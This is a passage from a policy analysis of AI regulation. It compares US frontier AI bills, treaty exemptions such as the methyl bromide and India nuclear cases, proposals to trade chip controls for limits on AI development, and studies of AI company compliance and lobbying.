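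If a lax certifier charged $2 million and prevented no harm, the developer would save $28 million and victims would lose another $30 million. Developers would prefer that certifier, so the proposal depends on the government's willingness to shut it down. Ball includes safeguards against this race to the bottom, but they would have to work against the financial interests of both certifiers and their clients.

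The July version of the FRONTIER Act also relied on independent assessors that the government would license. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, the head of Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, praised the bill for creating a competitive market of verifiers.

### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals on frontier safety that Congress had by 4 December 2026. Each of the three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

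| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Introduced in July; Trahan has released a summary of the revision but no full text | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Sponsors | Trahan, a Democrat, leads the revision | Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Two Democrats and one Republican |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
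| Main control | Outside review, but no binding federal safety standards | No release without approval | Government safety standards that models must meet |
| Stronger state laws | Survive | Survive | Survive |

The FRONTIER Act exempts developers whose models fall below 10^26 operations and puts the lightest duties on companies that only use other developers' tools, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The SAFE AI Act's main relief is that most duties would start only after 18 months, by which time developers may have released several new generations of models. The commerce secretary could still halt a dangerous model almost immediately.

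The SAFE AI draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Congress could adopt this rule alongside Ball's proposal, which would protect developers when a customer misuses a model, because the draft concerns what a model does unprompted. Courts would then have to decide which rule applied when an agent harmed someone while carrying out a vague instruction.

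Celeste Maloy of Utah, the draft's Republican sponsor, praised it for leaving room for states to set their own safeguards (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). So at least one Republican supported federal safety duties without requiring that they preempt state law.

Other Republicans may still demand preemption. From January, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They will need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives. Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's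 worst harms* (2026), and his administration asked Congress in March for a single national standard. He could therefore make preemption a condition of his signature, as Hochul made amendments a condition of hers.

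## Exemptions in treaties, for AI and for older dangers

Congress can bind developers in the United States but not in China. A treaty could bind developers in both countries, but only if both governments consent, and governments often ask for exemptions before they join.

### The Council of Europe's convention on AI

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI on 17 May 2024, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). The Framework Convention requires governments to ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including by assessing risks and giving people a way to challenge harmful decisions. Several non-members helped to draft it, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, according to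 Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first-ever international legally binding AI safety*.

The full duties cover public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. Three other areas get lighter treatment or none:

| Area | What the convention requires | Where the limit came from |
|---|---|---|
| Other private companies | Governments must address the risks, by applying the convention's principles or by "other appropriate measures" | The United States, reportedly backed by Canada, Japan and the UK |
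| National security | Governments need not apply the convention, but must still respect international law and democratic institutions | Governments on both sides of the Atlantic; the EU was writing a similar exemption into the AI Act |
| National defence | Nothing | The Council of Europe's founding statute, which excludes defence from its work |

The convention also does not cover research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It would therefore exclude much of a frontier developer's work on unreleased models.

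The clause on private companies caused the most argument. Euractiv reported in January 2024 that the United States wanted to exempt companies unless a government chose to include them, and that the European Commission was preparing to resist. The final text is a compromise that requires every government to address private companies but lets each decide how. Press accounts treated this flexibility as a concession to secure a US signature. Because the negotiations were closed, the evidence for that exchange is weaker than the evidence for Governor Hochul's bargain in New York.

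The United States, the UK and the EU were among the ten signatories of the Council of Europe's AI convention when it opened for signature on 5 September 2024. By June 2026 there were 21 signatories, but the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* showed only one ratification in October, by the EU. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member state.

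If the flexible clause was a concession to Washington, it has so far produced only a US signature, not ratification. Every member can use the clause, so other governments don't have to bargain for it. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to private companies, whereas Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures". But the clause may help governments with different legal systems to join. North Macedonia's justice minister, Igor Filkov, particularly welcomed the freedom it gives when his country signed in May 2026, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*.

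The EU declared that it would meet its treaty duties regarding private companies by implementing the AI Act, which it had already adopted. Its ratification therefore adds little by treaty scholars' measure of depth. The EU ratified eight days after its negotiators agreed to exempt machinery from the Act's high-risk rules, and its declaration does not commit it to keeping the Act as strict as it was.

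### Methyl bromide and the yearly exemption

The history of one exemption in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, is much better documented. Farmers used methyl bromide, a toxic gas that damages ozone, to kill pests in soil before planting. Developed countries had to stop producing and importing it by 2005, and developing countries by 2015, except for "critical" uses.

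A use qualified only if losing methyl bromide would cause significant market disruption and the user had no feasible alternative that was acceptable for health and the environment. EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information* quotes these tests from a decision of the treaty's members. A further condition was that existing stocks could not meet the need. Each request went through several stages:

1. A user applied to its own government.
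2. The government decided whether to nominate the use to the other treaty members.
3. An international committee of technical experts assessed the nomination. It could recommend the full amount, recommend less or ask for more evidence.
4. The treaty's members set a tonnage for a particular country, use and year.
5. The government licensed the use, then reported how much users had consumed and how much remained.

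A full round took up to three years in the United States. The UN Environment Programme's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2024) lists what the members authorised. The table gives the amounts for selected years, in tonnes.

| Year | Countries with the 2005 deadline | Countries with the 2015 deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 16,050 | – |
| 2007 | 9,161 | – |
| 2009 | 5,255 | – |
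| 2011 | 2,343 | – |
| 2013 | 611 | – |
| 2015 | 412 | 333 |
| 2017 | 35 | 255 |
| 2019 | 34 | 82 |
| 2021 | 34 | 36 |
| 2024 | 3.9 | 0 |

The last exemption was for a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where groundwater protections ruled out the other main fumigants. Members authorised 2.85 tonnes of methyl bromide for 2025. That June, Canada's pesticide regulator cancelled its use on soil before planting, according to *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?* (2025).

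The exemptions were generous at first. The United States obtained about 60% of the 2005 total, equal to 37% of its 1991 baseline. US companies held almost 13,000 tonnes in stock in 2004, more than the country's whole 2005 exemption of 9,553 tonnes. The experts point out that private owners may not make their stocks available to farmers, but the condition on stocks evidently didn't stop large new authorisations. Governments with the 2005 deadline had asked for 18,704 tonnes for that year, and the review cut this by 14%.

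Actual use could differ from the authorised amounts because farmers could also draw on old stocks. The committee thinks about 1,000 tonnes may remain unreported. Even so, countries reported that they had eliminated more than 99% of global consumption for non-exempt uses by the end of 2022.

The yearly review can't explain the whole decline in critical uses. Farmers also found other ways to control pests, and an international fund helped developing countries switch. But a comparison with another exemption in the same treaty suggests that the review mattered. Countries may use methyl bromide to fumigate goods for quarantine and before shipment without a yearly limit, and that use stayed at roughly 10,000 tonnes a year while critical uses nearly disappeared. The comparison is only suggestive, because quarantine pests may be harder to kill by other means.

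### The nuclear waiver for India

The Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinates the export rules of countries that sell nuclear materials and technology. Its guidelines generally bar sales to countries that are not recognised nuclear-weapon states unless they accept international inspection of all their nuclear facilities. India had tested nuclear weapons, refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and kept its military facilities closed to inspectors.

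On 6 September 2008 the group's 45 members agreed by consensus to excuse India from this condition, on the basis of a US draft, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008). Members could now sell to India's civilian facilities if those were under inspection. The text of the waiver, in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *INFCIRC/734* (2008), lists what India had undertaken to do:

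- separate its civilian facilities from its military ones and open the civilian ones to inspection
- accept a further agreement giving inspectors wider access
- withhold enrichment and reprocessing technology from countries that lacked it
- adopt the group's export rules
- continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests and support a treaty to end production of material for weapons

The members stated that they were adopting the new policy "based on" these commitments, so the exchange is documented. But India had not tested a weapon since 1998, and the text describes its steps as voluntary. India's clearest additional concession was to accept the new inspections. It didn't have to stop making weapons or the material for them.

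The waiver has no expiry date and does not directly mention a future Indian test. If a member thinks circumstances have changed, the group must meet and consult. Each government can still stop its own sales, but the group works by consensus, so one supporter of India could prevent a joint response.

In his *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2008), the Indian prime minister said the group's waiver for India recognised the country's "impeccable non-proliferation credentials". The US government argued that the waiver would bring India into the non-proliferation mainstream. The Arms Control Association, a US advocacy group, rejected that argument in its *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) and called the waiver a "nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". WILPF, a women's peace organisation, said that the waiver violated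 the NPT and that the United States had put strong pressure on six governments that objected.

Both sides can point to later events. India accepted the promised inspections and has not resumed testing. But its arsenal has grown, and critics argue that importing uranium for power stations left more of India's own uranium for weapons. In 2010 China agreed to supply two more reactors to Pakistan, which is also outside the NPT and had no waiver. China said an older agreement covered the sale, so it did not rely on India's waiver as a precedent. But governments that had just excused India were in a weaker position to insist on the rule.

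### How the designs differ

The India waiver and the methyl bromide exemptions both let governments do something their shared rules would otherwise have prohibited, but they placed very different burdens on whoever wanted the exemption to continue.

| Feature | Methyl bromide, critical uses | India waiver | AI convention, private companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Each authorisation covers a set year | None | None |
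| Outside technical review | Experts assess every request | None required before the waiver | None required before a government chooses its measures |
| Published quantities | Tonnes by country and use | Members tell each other about approved sales | None |
| Cost to the user | Repeated applications, a plan to end the use and reports on stocks | Commitments made at the start, some already in practice | A declaration |

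The expiry date probably mattered most. A strawberry grower who wanted methyl bromide for another year needed a new decision from the treaty's members, whereas India's waiver stays in force unless someone acts to end it. Published tonnages also let other governments see whether a country was reducing its use, and made requests for an increase hard to hide.

None of these arrangements charged a fee like the one that makes an escape clause credible in a trade agreement. Methyl bromide users mainly had to complete paperwork. Paperwork would hardly burden a frontier developer, but an expiry date and a published quantity could still restrain one.

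An AI treaty could copy most of the methyl bromide procedure. If members agreed to limit the computing power used to train any model, a state that wanted a larger model for medical research could apply for permission to exceed the limit in a single training run. It would state the number of operations and submit its safeguards to outside review, and the permission would end with the run. But the review would have to finish within weeks, because several generations of models could appear during a three-year procedure.

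### Trading chips for limits on development

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. China asked for looser controls during trade talks in 2025, according to Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025). Some analysts think Washington should offer to loosen these controls in return for an agreement on AI safety.

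Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, made this case to The Wire China in May 2026. In his proposed agreement, both governments would review models before release and ban open weights for the most capable ones. If necessary, the United States would loosen or remove its chip controls as a "sweetener". Mallaby argues that the controls have left China only about six months behind, so the United States would give up little. Both countries would also benefit from keeping dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists.

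Mallaby's proposal mainly controls releases. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes much further and proposes restricting development itself. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training, track AI chips, check how their owners used them and prohibit some research. Access to chips could be part of what countries receive in return for accepting such limits.

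Each side has some reason to accept such a trade. China would get more computing power, and US developers could slow down with less fear that Chinese ones would overtake them. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that China won't accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They propose that the United States seek a mutual agreement by threatening to throttle China.

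The value of the concession is disputed. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) reports that Chinese suppliers were on course to take nearly 80% of China's AI server market in 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports few Chinese orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip China is allowed to buy. But a large share of a restricted market can still be a small amount of computing power. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on chip controls, expected China to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as US firms that year.

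Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates how the choice could affect the ratio of US computing power to China's in 2030. The table shows the ratio if Washington sells Chinese firms remote access through US cloud companies, and if it enforces strict controls instead.

| China's own chip production | Remote access sold | Strict controls |
|---|---|---|
| Grows slowly | 5 to 1 | 17 to 1 |
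| Grows quickly | 3 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Access is therefore a much bigger concession if China's chip industry struggles, which is also when China would want it most.

McGuire opposes the trade. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he argues that China would be unlikely to keep an agreement that nobody could verify, and would use the chips to catch up. He would tighten the controls until the US lead grew from eight months to as much as two years, so that China had more reason to negotiate and to fear punishment for cheating. His evidence includes an official dialogue in 2024, to which the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. That episode suggests China would value relief from the controls, which a trade requires, but it is weak evidence of whether China would honour the limits.

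Tighter controls have their own risk. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, warns that openly trying to hold China back will make technical talks harder. It is also unclear how far ahead the United States would need to be before it could slow down. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington, and none had a clear answer.

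The United States may not need to make concessions to China to get its agreement to a moderate slowdown. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the US has about nine times as much computing power as China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds that Chinese developers learn from US models, so they would also slow down somewhat if US companies held new models back. These arguments support some domestic regulation, but there is still a case for a treaty if both countries are approaching a dangerous capability.

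### What the two governments have agreed

The US government has already sold relief from chip controls, though not in exchange for safety commitments. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of H200 chips to China in return for 25% of the revenue, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that opposed the decision.

At a summit in September 2026, China and the US agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The US trade representative said that his side had taken national-security export controls "off the table". On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese use of US chips in overseas data centres. Days later, after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always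 take part in military decisions involving AI.

China therefore accepted some modest commitments while the United States was tightening its controls. This supports the proposal in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) to keep export controls out of the talks and concentrate on exchanging technical practices. But an incident channel requires China to give up very little, so its willingness to accept one doesn't show that it would limit its most advanced models without compensation.

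### Who performs first, and who can check

A deal that trades chips for limits on AI training is fragile because a government can't easily recover chips it has shipped, while a developer can resume forbidden training in secret. The US has also banned, licensed and restricted chips for China within two years, so China could reasonably fear that a new president or Congress would cut off supplies after it had slowed its AI development.

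Suppose that China values chip access at 5 a month and loses 3 a month by obeying the limits. If the United States delivers a year's supply at the start, China receives 60 and can save 36 by secretly ignoring the limits. If the United States instead rents out the same computing power by the month, it can stop when it detects a breach. China then gains 24 over the year by complying. If it cheats and the United States notices after four months, it gains only 20. If detection takes five months, it gains 25, which is more than it would gain by complying.

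Monthly access through the cloud protects the United States but leaves China exposed to a sudden cut-off. Delivering chips in small batches would divide the risk more evenly. Both arrangements depend on how quickly each side can detect a breach by the other, including breaches by US developers.

Detection was easier in the older cases. Governments could count the tonnes of methyl bromide produced and imported, although some stocks escaped the records. Inspectors in India could work from a list of civilian facilities. According to Mallaby, the Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith doubts the nuclear comparison because civilian reactors look fundamentally different from weapons, while AI has no such clear boundary. The same chips can run a hospital's software and train a prohibited model.

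Counting chips would still help, because few companies can make the most advanced ones and large data centres are hard to hide. But training methods keep improving, so a fixed limit on computing power would permit more capable models each year. With methyl bromide, technical progress helped regulators, because better substitutes reduced the demand for exemptions. An AI developer may want its exemption more as the technology becomes more valuable.

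The damage a single exemption could do also differs. A few tonnes of methyl bromide add slightly to a global problem, so falling totals are good evidence of success. But a single exempt training run could produce a catastrophically dangerous model even if every other developer complied. AI is closer in this respect to nuclear weapons, where one diversion of nuclear material can matter enormously.

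The two governments could work out how to verify a deal before they settle its terms. IFP, a US think tank, recommends that they use their AI dialogue to prepare verification measures and guidelines for rapid growth in capabilities. They could begin by testing verification methods at a few agreed data centres, without easing any chip controls or accepting any limit on training.

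## Studies of compliance and of company influence

Governments may need access to data centres to verify a treaty on AI. Researchers who check whether companies keep their voluntary promises have had much less information, mainly what the companies publish about themselves. Others have studied how companies try to influence rules before they are adopted.

### Scoring the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They scored the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024. A company earned a point only if its own publications, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks and press reports didn't count. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on about 76%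 of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. Membership may explain little of this gap, since the leading developers probably already had more safety work to publish.

| Commitment or indicator | Result |
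|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | Average of 92% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | Average of 34%; eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | Average of 17%; eleven companies scored zero |
| Sharing non-public information with the government | Only OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Giving trust and safety teams real resources or authority | Only Google and Inflection |
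| Helping citizens understand the technology | No company |

(The paper also gives an average of 23% for protecting weights, but the individual scores it reports fit the lower figure.)

A company can score zero without having broken a promise, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Companies also have good reason to keep quiet about how they guard their models. But at least one company met each of the three indicators on weight security, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

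Some scores also reflect duties that applied little or not at all. Several companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images because they made no models that produce either. Others scored zero for protecting model weights although they mostly used other companies' models. The researchers scored each company's flagship model, but the commitments covered only models more powerful than earlier ones.

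The scoring was generous in places too. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Every company reported what its models could do, which it would want to advertise anyway. The study doesn't estimate what the companies would have done without signing, so it can't show how much the commitments changed their behaviour.

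### Full marks for an empty duty

A compliance score also measures a company only against the duties currently in its policy. Suppose a safety policy contains ten duties and the company fulfils six, for a score of 60%. If it deletes the other four, its score rises to 100% without any change in its conduct. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom raised the same objection to the good compliance record of treaties that required little change from states.

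One remedy is to grade companies against a standard they don't write. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, does this for nine companies on 37 indicators. Seven experts reviewed evidence gathered up to 3 June and gave grades on the US school scale. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Of the eight companies also graded in the previous edition, four got lower grades and only Meta improved.

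The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. A score based on each company's current policy would miss this, because that policy no longer contains the original pledge. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

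The index also describes a newer kind of promise. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on verifiable terms. If the others don't stop, a company can continue as before without breaking this promise.

The grades have weaknesses. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Two of the indicators record whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing with the institute. Mistral came last even though it signed the EU's Code of Practice and is subject to the AI Act, so a low grade is weak evidence of which legal duties a company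 has.

### What happened in the chemical industry

The chemical industry provides a much better test of promises without penalties. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public trust in chemical companies fell. In 1989 their US trade association created Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and more than 100 management practices, and made it a condition of membership.

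King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They used data from the Toxic Release Inventory, to which US law requires factories to report their emissions. The data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. Of those companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

They proceeded in four steps:

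1. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, using the size of spill that triggers an emergency response. That is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much.
2. For every year and branch of the industry, they estimated the emissions to expect from a facility of a given size.
3. They scored each facility by how far it exceeded or fell below that estimate, then combined the scores for each company.
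4. They compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

Members were dirtier than similar companies when the programme began, and they then improved more slowly. But the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, a test that depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore good evidence that membership brought no visible benefit, but weak evidence that it did harm.

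Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, but it would have been misleading for the association to present this as a success. After 1990, non-members began to improve faster, while members improved no faster than before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned critics' attention to companies outside it.

The programme's rules made it easy to join and do little. Companies assessed themselves, outside checks were not required, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes" without specifying how much or which wastes, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. Membership also made it harder to distinguish careless companies from careful ones. AI companies that set their own risk thresholds under the Seoul commitments have similar freedom.

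Members disputed the conclusion. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that the Georgia-Pacific Corporation still considered the programme effective, while Lenox remained sceptical of self-regulation in general. The members had a fair point, since the codes also covered worker safety and emergency planning, which emissions data don't measure. King and Lenox also acknowledged that members might have appeared to pollute more because they reported their emissions more carefully.

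The programme later added mandatory compliance and audits, a change Basta praised in the trade magazine Chemical Processing. The results from the 1990s can't be applied to that stricter version. But *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) still lists shirking and free riding among the main obstacles to self-regulation, and attributes them partly to the fact that one company's failure harms the whole industry.

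King and Lenox contrast the programme with the nuclear power industry's safety body, which had a regulator's backing. Twice, that body gave the regulator its own assessment of a plant, and one of the resulting inspections led to a shutdown. The AI companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 have promised outside audits, but no agency is responsible for acting on them.

AI also has no equivalent of the emissions inventory. King and Lenox could test the chemical industry's claims because the law required members and non-members to report the same things in the same units. The incident reports that California and New York now require may eventually help, though they will record only some of the harm and little about near misses.

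### How companies try to influence the rules

Compliance studies start after somebody has written the duty. For the earlier stage, Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, conducted 17 interviews in early 2024 with experts from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States. None then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewees named these channels of influence most often:

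| Channel | Interviews |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by promoting company policies as a model for regulation | 15 |
| Advocacy, including private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Funding academics or giving them computing power | 10 |
| Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| The status of executives and technical experts | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

The counts show how many interviews a channel came up in, not how well it works. The researchers gave interviewees a list of channels and asked specifically about harmful influence, which probably raised the counts. Even so, most interviewees did not think industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

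Wei and colleagues define capture as requiring both industry influence and an outcome against the public interest. The second is hard to establish when people disagree about what the public interest is. The interviewees proposed 14 different goals for AI regulation, including harm prevention, innovation and privacy.

Most interviewees feared that industry would get weak rules or none. A former congressional staffer worried about exemptions for particular companies, and a European researcher cited attempts to widen the AI Act's open-source exemption and raise its compute thresholds. Two interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded Mistral and lobbied for a provision exempting it from parts of the Act. These accounts don't show that the lobbying led to the final Act's exemption for open models.

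In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched news coverage of major AI events for signs of corporate influence. They identified 27 established patterns, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. News reports can show that companies use a tactic, but they are much less reliable evidence of whether it changed a law. Reporters are also more likely to cover successful or scandalous lobbying than meetings that produced no result.

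Lobbying figures have a similar limit, because they show that companies have far more access than their critics but not what that access achieved. The digital industry's annual spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025, according to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back of digital rights* (2026). That total also covers lobbying on privacy, advertising and other digital policy. In the United States, Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI more than doubled in 2023, with industry hiring 85% of them.

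### Comparing requests with results

Researchers can better assess the results of lobbying by comparing what companies asked for with what officials wrote. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, did this for the European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposals, which covered privacy law as well as the AI amendments. The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry?* (2026) reports that seven of the eight major changes the two groups examined closely matched the positions of large technology companies and their lobby groups.

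Some of the Commission's proposals closely match what industry wanted. DigitalEurope, a trade association, wanted to abolish the public register of AI systems, and the Commission proposed to drop registration for systems that companies had judged not to be high-risk. Other matches are looser. Google wanted companies to be able to refuse people's requests for their own data when answering would take disproportionate effort. The Commission instead proposed letting companies refuse when a person abuses the right to ask, a different rule that would also help Google.

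The comparison also covers only the proposal. Legislators later restored the registration requirement, so one of the clearest matches did not become law. The machinery exemption, the most contested change in the final AI amendments, took shape in later negotiations, so the comparison leaves it out. Studying a first draft can therefore both overstate and understate what industry won.

Another problem is that the comparison measures the share of proposed changes that companies had requested, rather than the share of companies' requests that officials took up. A group that makes enough requests will have asked for almost any deregulatory change officials propose. Suppose companies ask for 40 changes and officials propose eight, seven of which were on the companies' list. Then 87.5% of the proposed changes match a request, but officials took up only 17.5% of the requests.

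In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal AI proposals and requests for information to see whether companies dominate the evidence that regulators receive. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone let industry capture regulators by controlling their information.

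That result is limited because a company can make its case in a private meeting, the kind of advocacy that most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees mentioned, and submit a short comment for the record. The number of citations also doesn't show which comments officials found persuasive.

Tran and colleagues review earlier studies of influence, which reached mixed conclusions. Some found that businesses have a disproportionate effect on final rules, while others found at best a weak link between what commenters request and what the rules contain. In one analysis of 854 federal rules, agencies made no change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the instances where they cited a comment. Agencies may cite a comment mainly to protect the rule in court, so a citation of a company's argument doesn't prove that the argument changed the rule.

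### Safety work as an argument against regulation

Companies can also influence rules through the technology they build. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that tools meant to protect people can also help companies avoid regulation or shape it. They take the distinction between avoiding and shaping regulation from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who drew it in 2003, when developers of file-sharing software were designing around copyright law.

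Some practices help a company avoid existing rules. Encrypting data protects users, but it can also help a company argue that privacy law no longer covers the data. Releasing a model openly may help researchers and also qualify the developer for an exemption. Other practices help a company influence future rules. A company that publishes its own safety tests can present itself as the natural authority on testing, then argue that voluntary standards are enough.

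The argument relies partly on what companies have told governments. In its 2024 response to California's SB 1047, Anthropic said that the "nascency" of AI testing was a reason not to legislate too prescriptively too early. In 2023, OpenAI told US officials that they should concentrate on improving immature tests. Google told the EU that it wanted to prioritise privacy-protecting techniques, but that these would make some of the draft AI Act's data requirements difficult to meet.

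These statements are good evidence that companies use technical arguments to influence law, but they don't show that the arguments are wrong or insincere. AI testing was immature in 2024, and Anthropic's trouble with its own thresholds two years later suggests it was still immature then. Anthropic also came to view the amended SB 1047 favourably, so it was not using the argument to oppose all regulation. Yew and Judge do not claim that the technologies fail to protect people.

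Their argument is more persuasive when a company says tests are too unreliable for a law to require but cites them to assure the public that its own model is safe. If the tests are that unreliable, they are also weak evidence of the model's safety. A legislator who hears both claims could reasonably ask for a law that requires testing and lets a regulator update the methods. This would address the concern that the science is immature without leaving companies to regulate themselves.

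### When lobbying explains the outcome

A law can also match a request because officials already agreed with the request. For example, trade associations lobbied hard to delay the AI Act's high-risk duties, but the late technical standards would probably have led to some delay anyway. Lobbying may still have influenced the length or timing of the delay.

Cases are more informative when companies got something that legislators had first resisted. The late cuts that legislators made to California's SB 53 to satisfy opponents are a better example than the European delay. Failed attempts also count, such as the industry-backed effort in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI.

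Companies don't always lobby for weaker rules. Anthropic, for example, supported SB 53. Wei and colleagues' interviewees suggested that some companies that support regulation may sincerely want safer products, while others may want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new costs while competitors have to catch up. Wei and colleagues add that many companies that publicly support regulation are much less supportive in private.

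Stigler's theory of capture suggests that large developers will seek rules that keep out smaller rivals. Ball replies that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades, and that schools, lawyers, media companies and other groups threatened by AI could also put pressure on a regulator. Only three interviews in Wei and colleagues' study covered the use of AI policy to affect competition. One interviewee thought legal barriers hardly mattered when a training run could cost a billion dollars. Legal barriers matter more to companies that adapt existing models, which don't need a billion dollars to start but may struggle to pay for audits.

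To separate these explanations, a researcher could list everything companies requested before officials began drafting, including requests for stricter rules. The researcher could then record which requests legislators opposed at that point and count how many of those became law.
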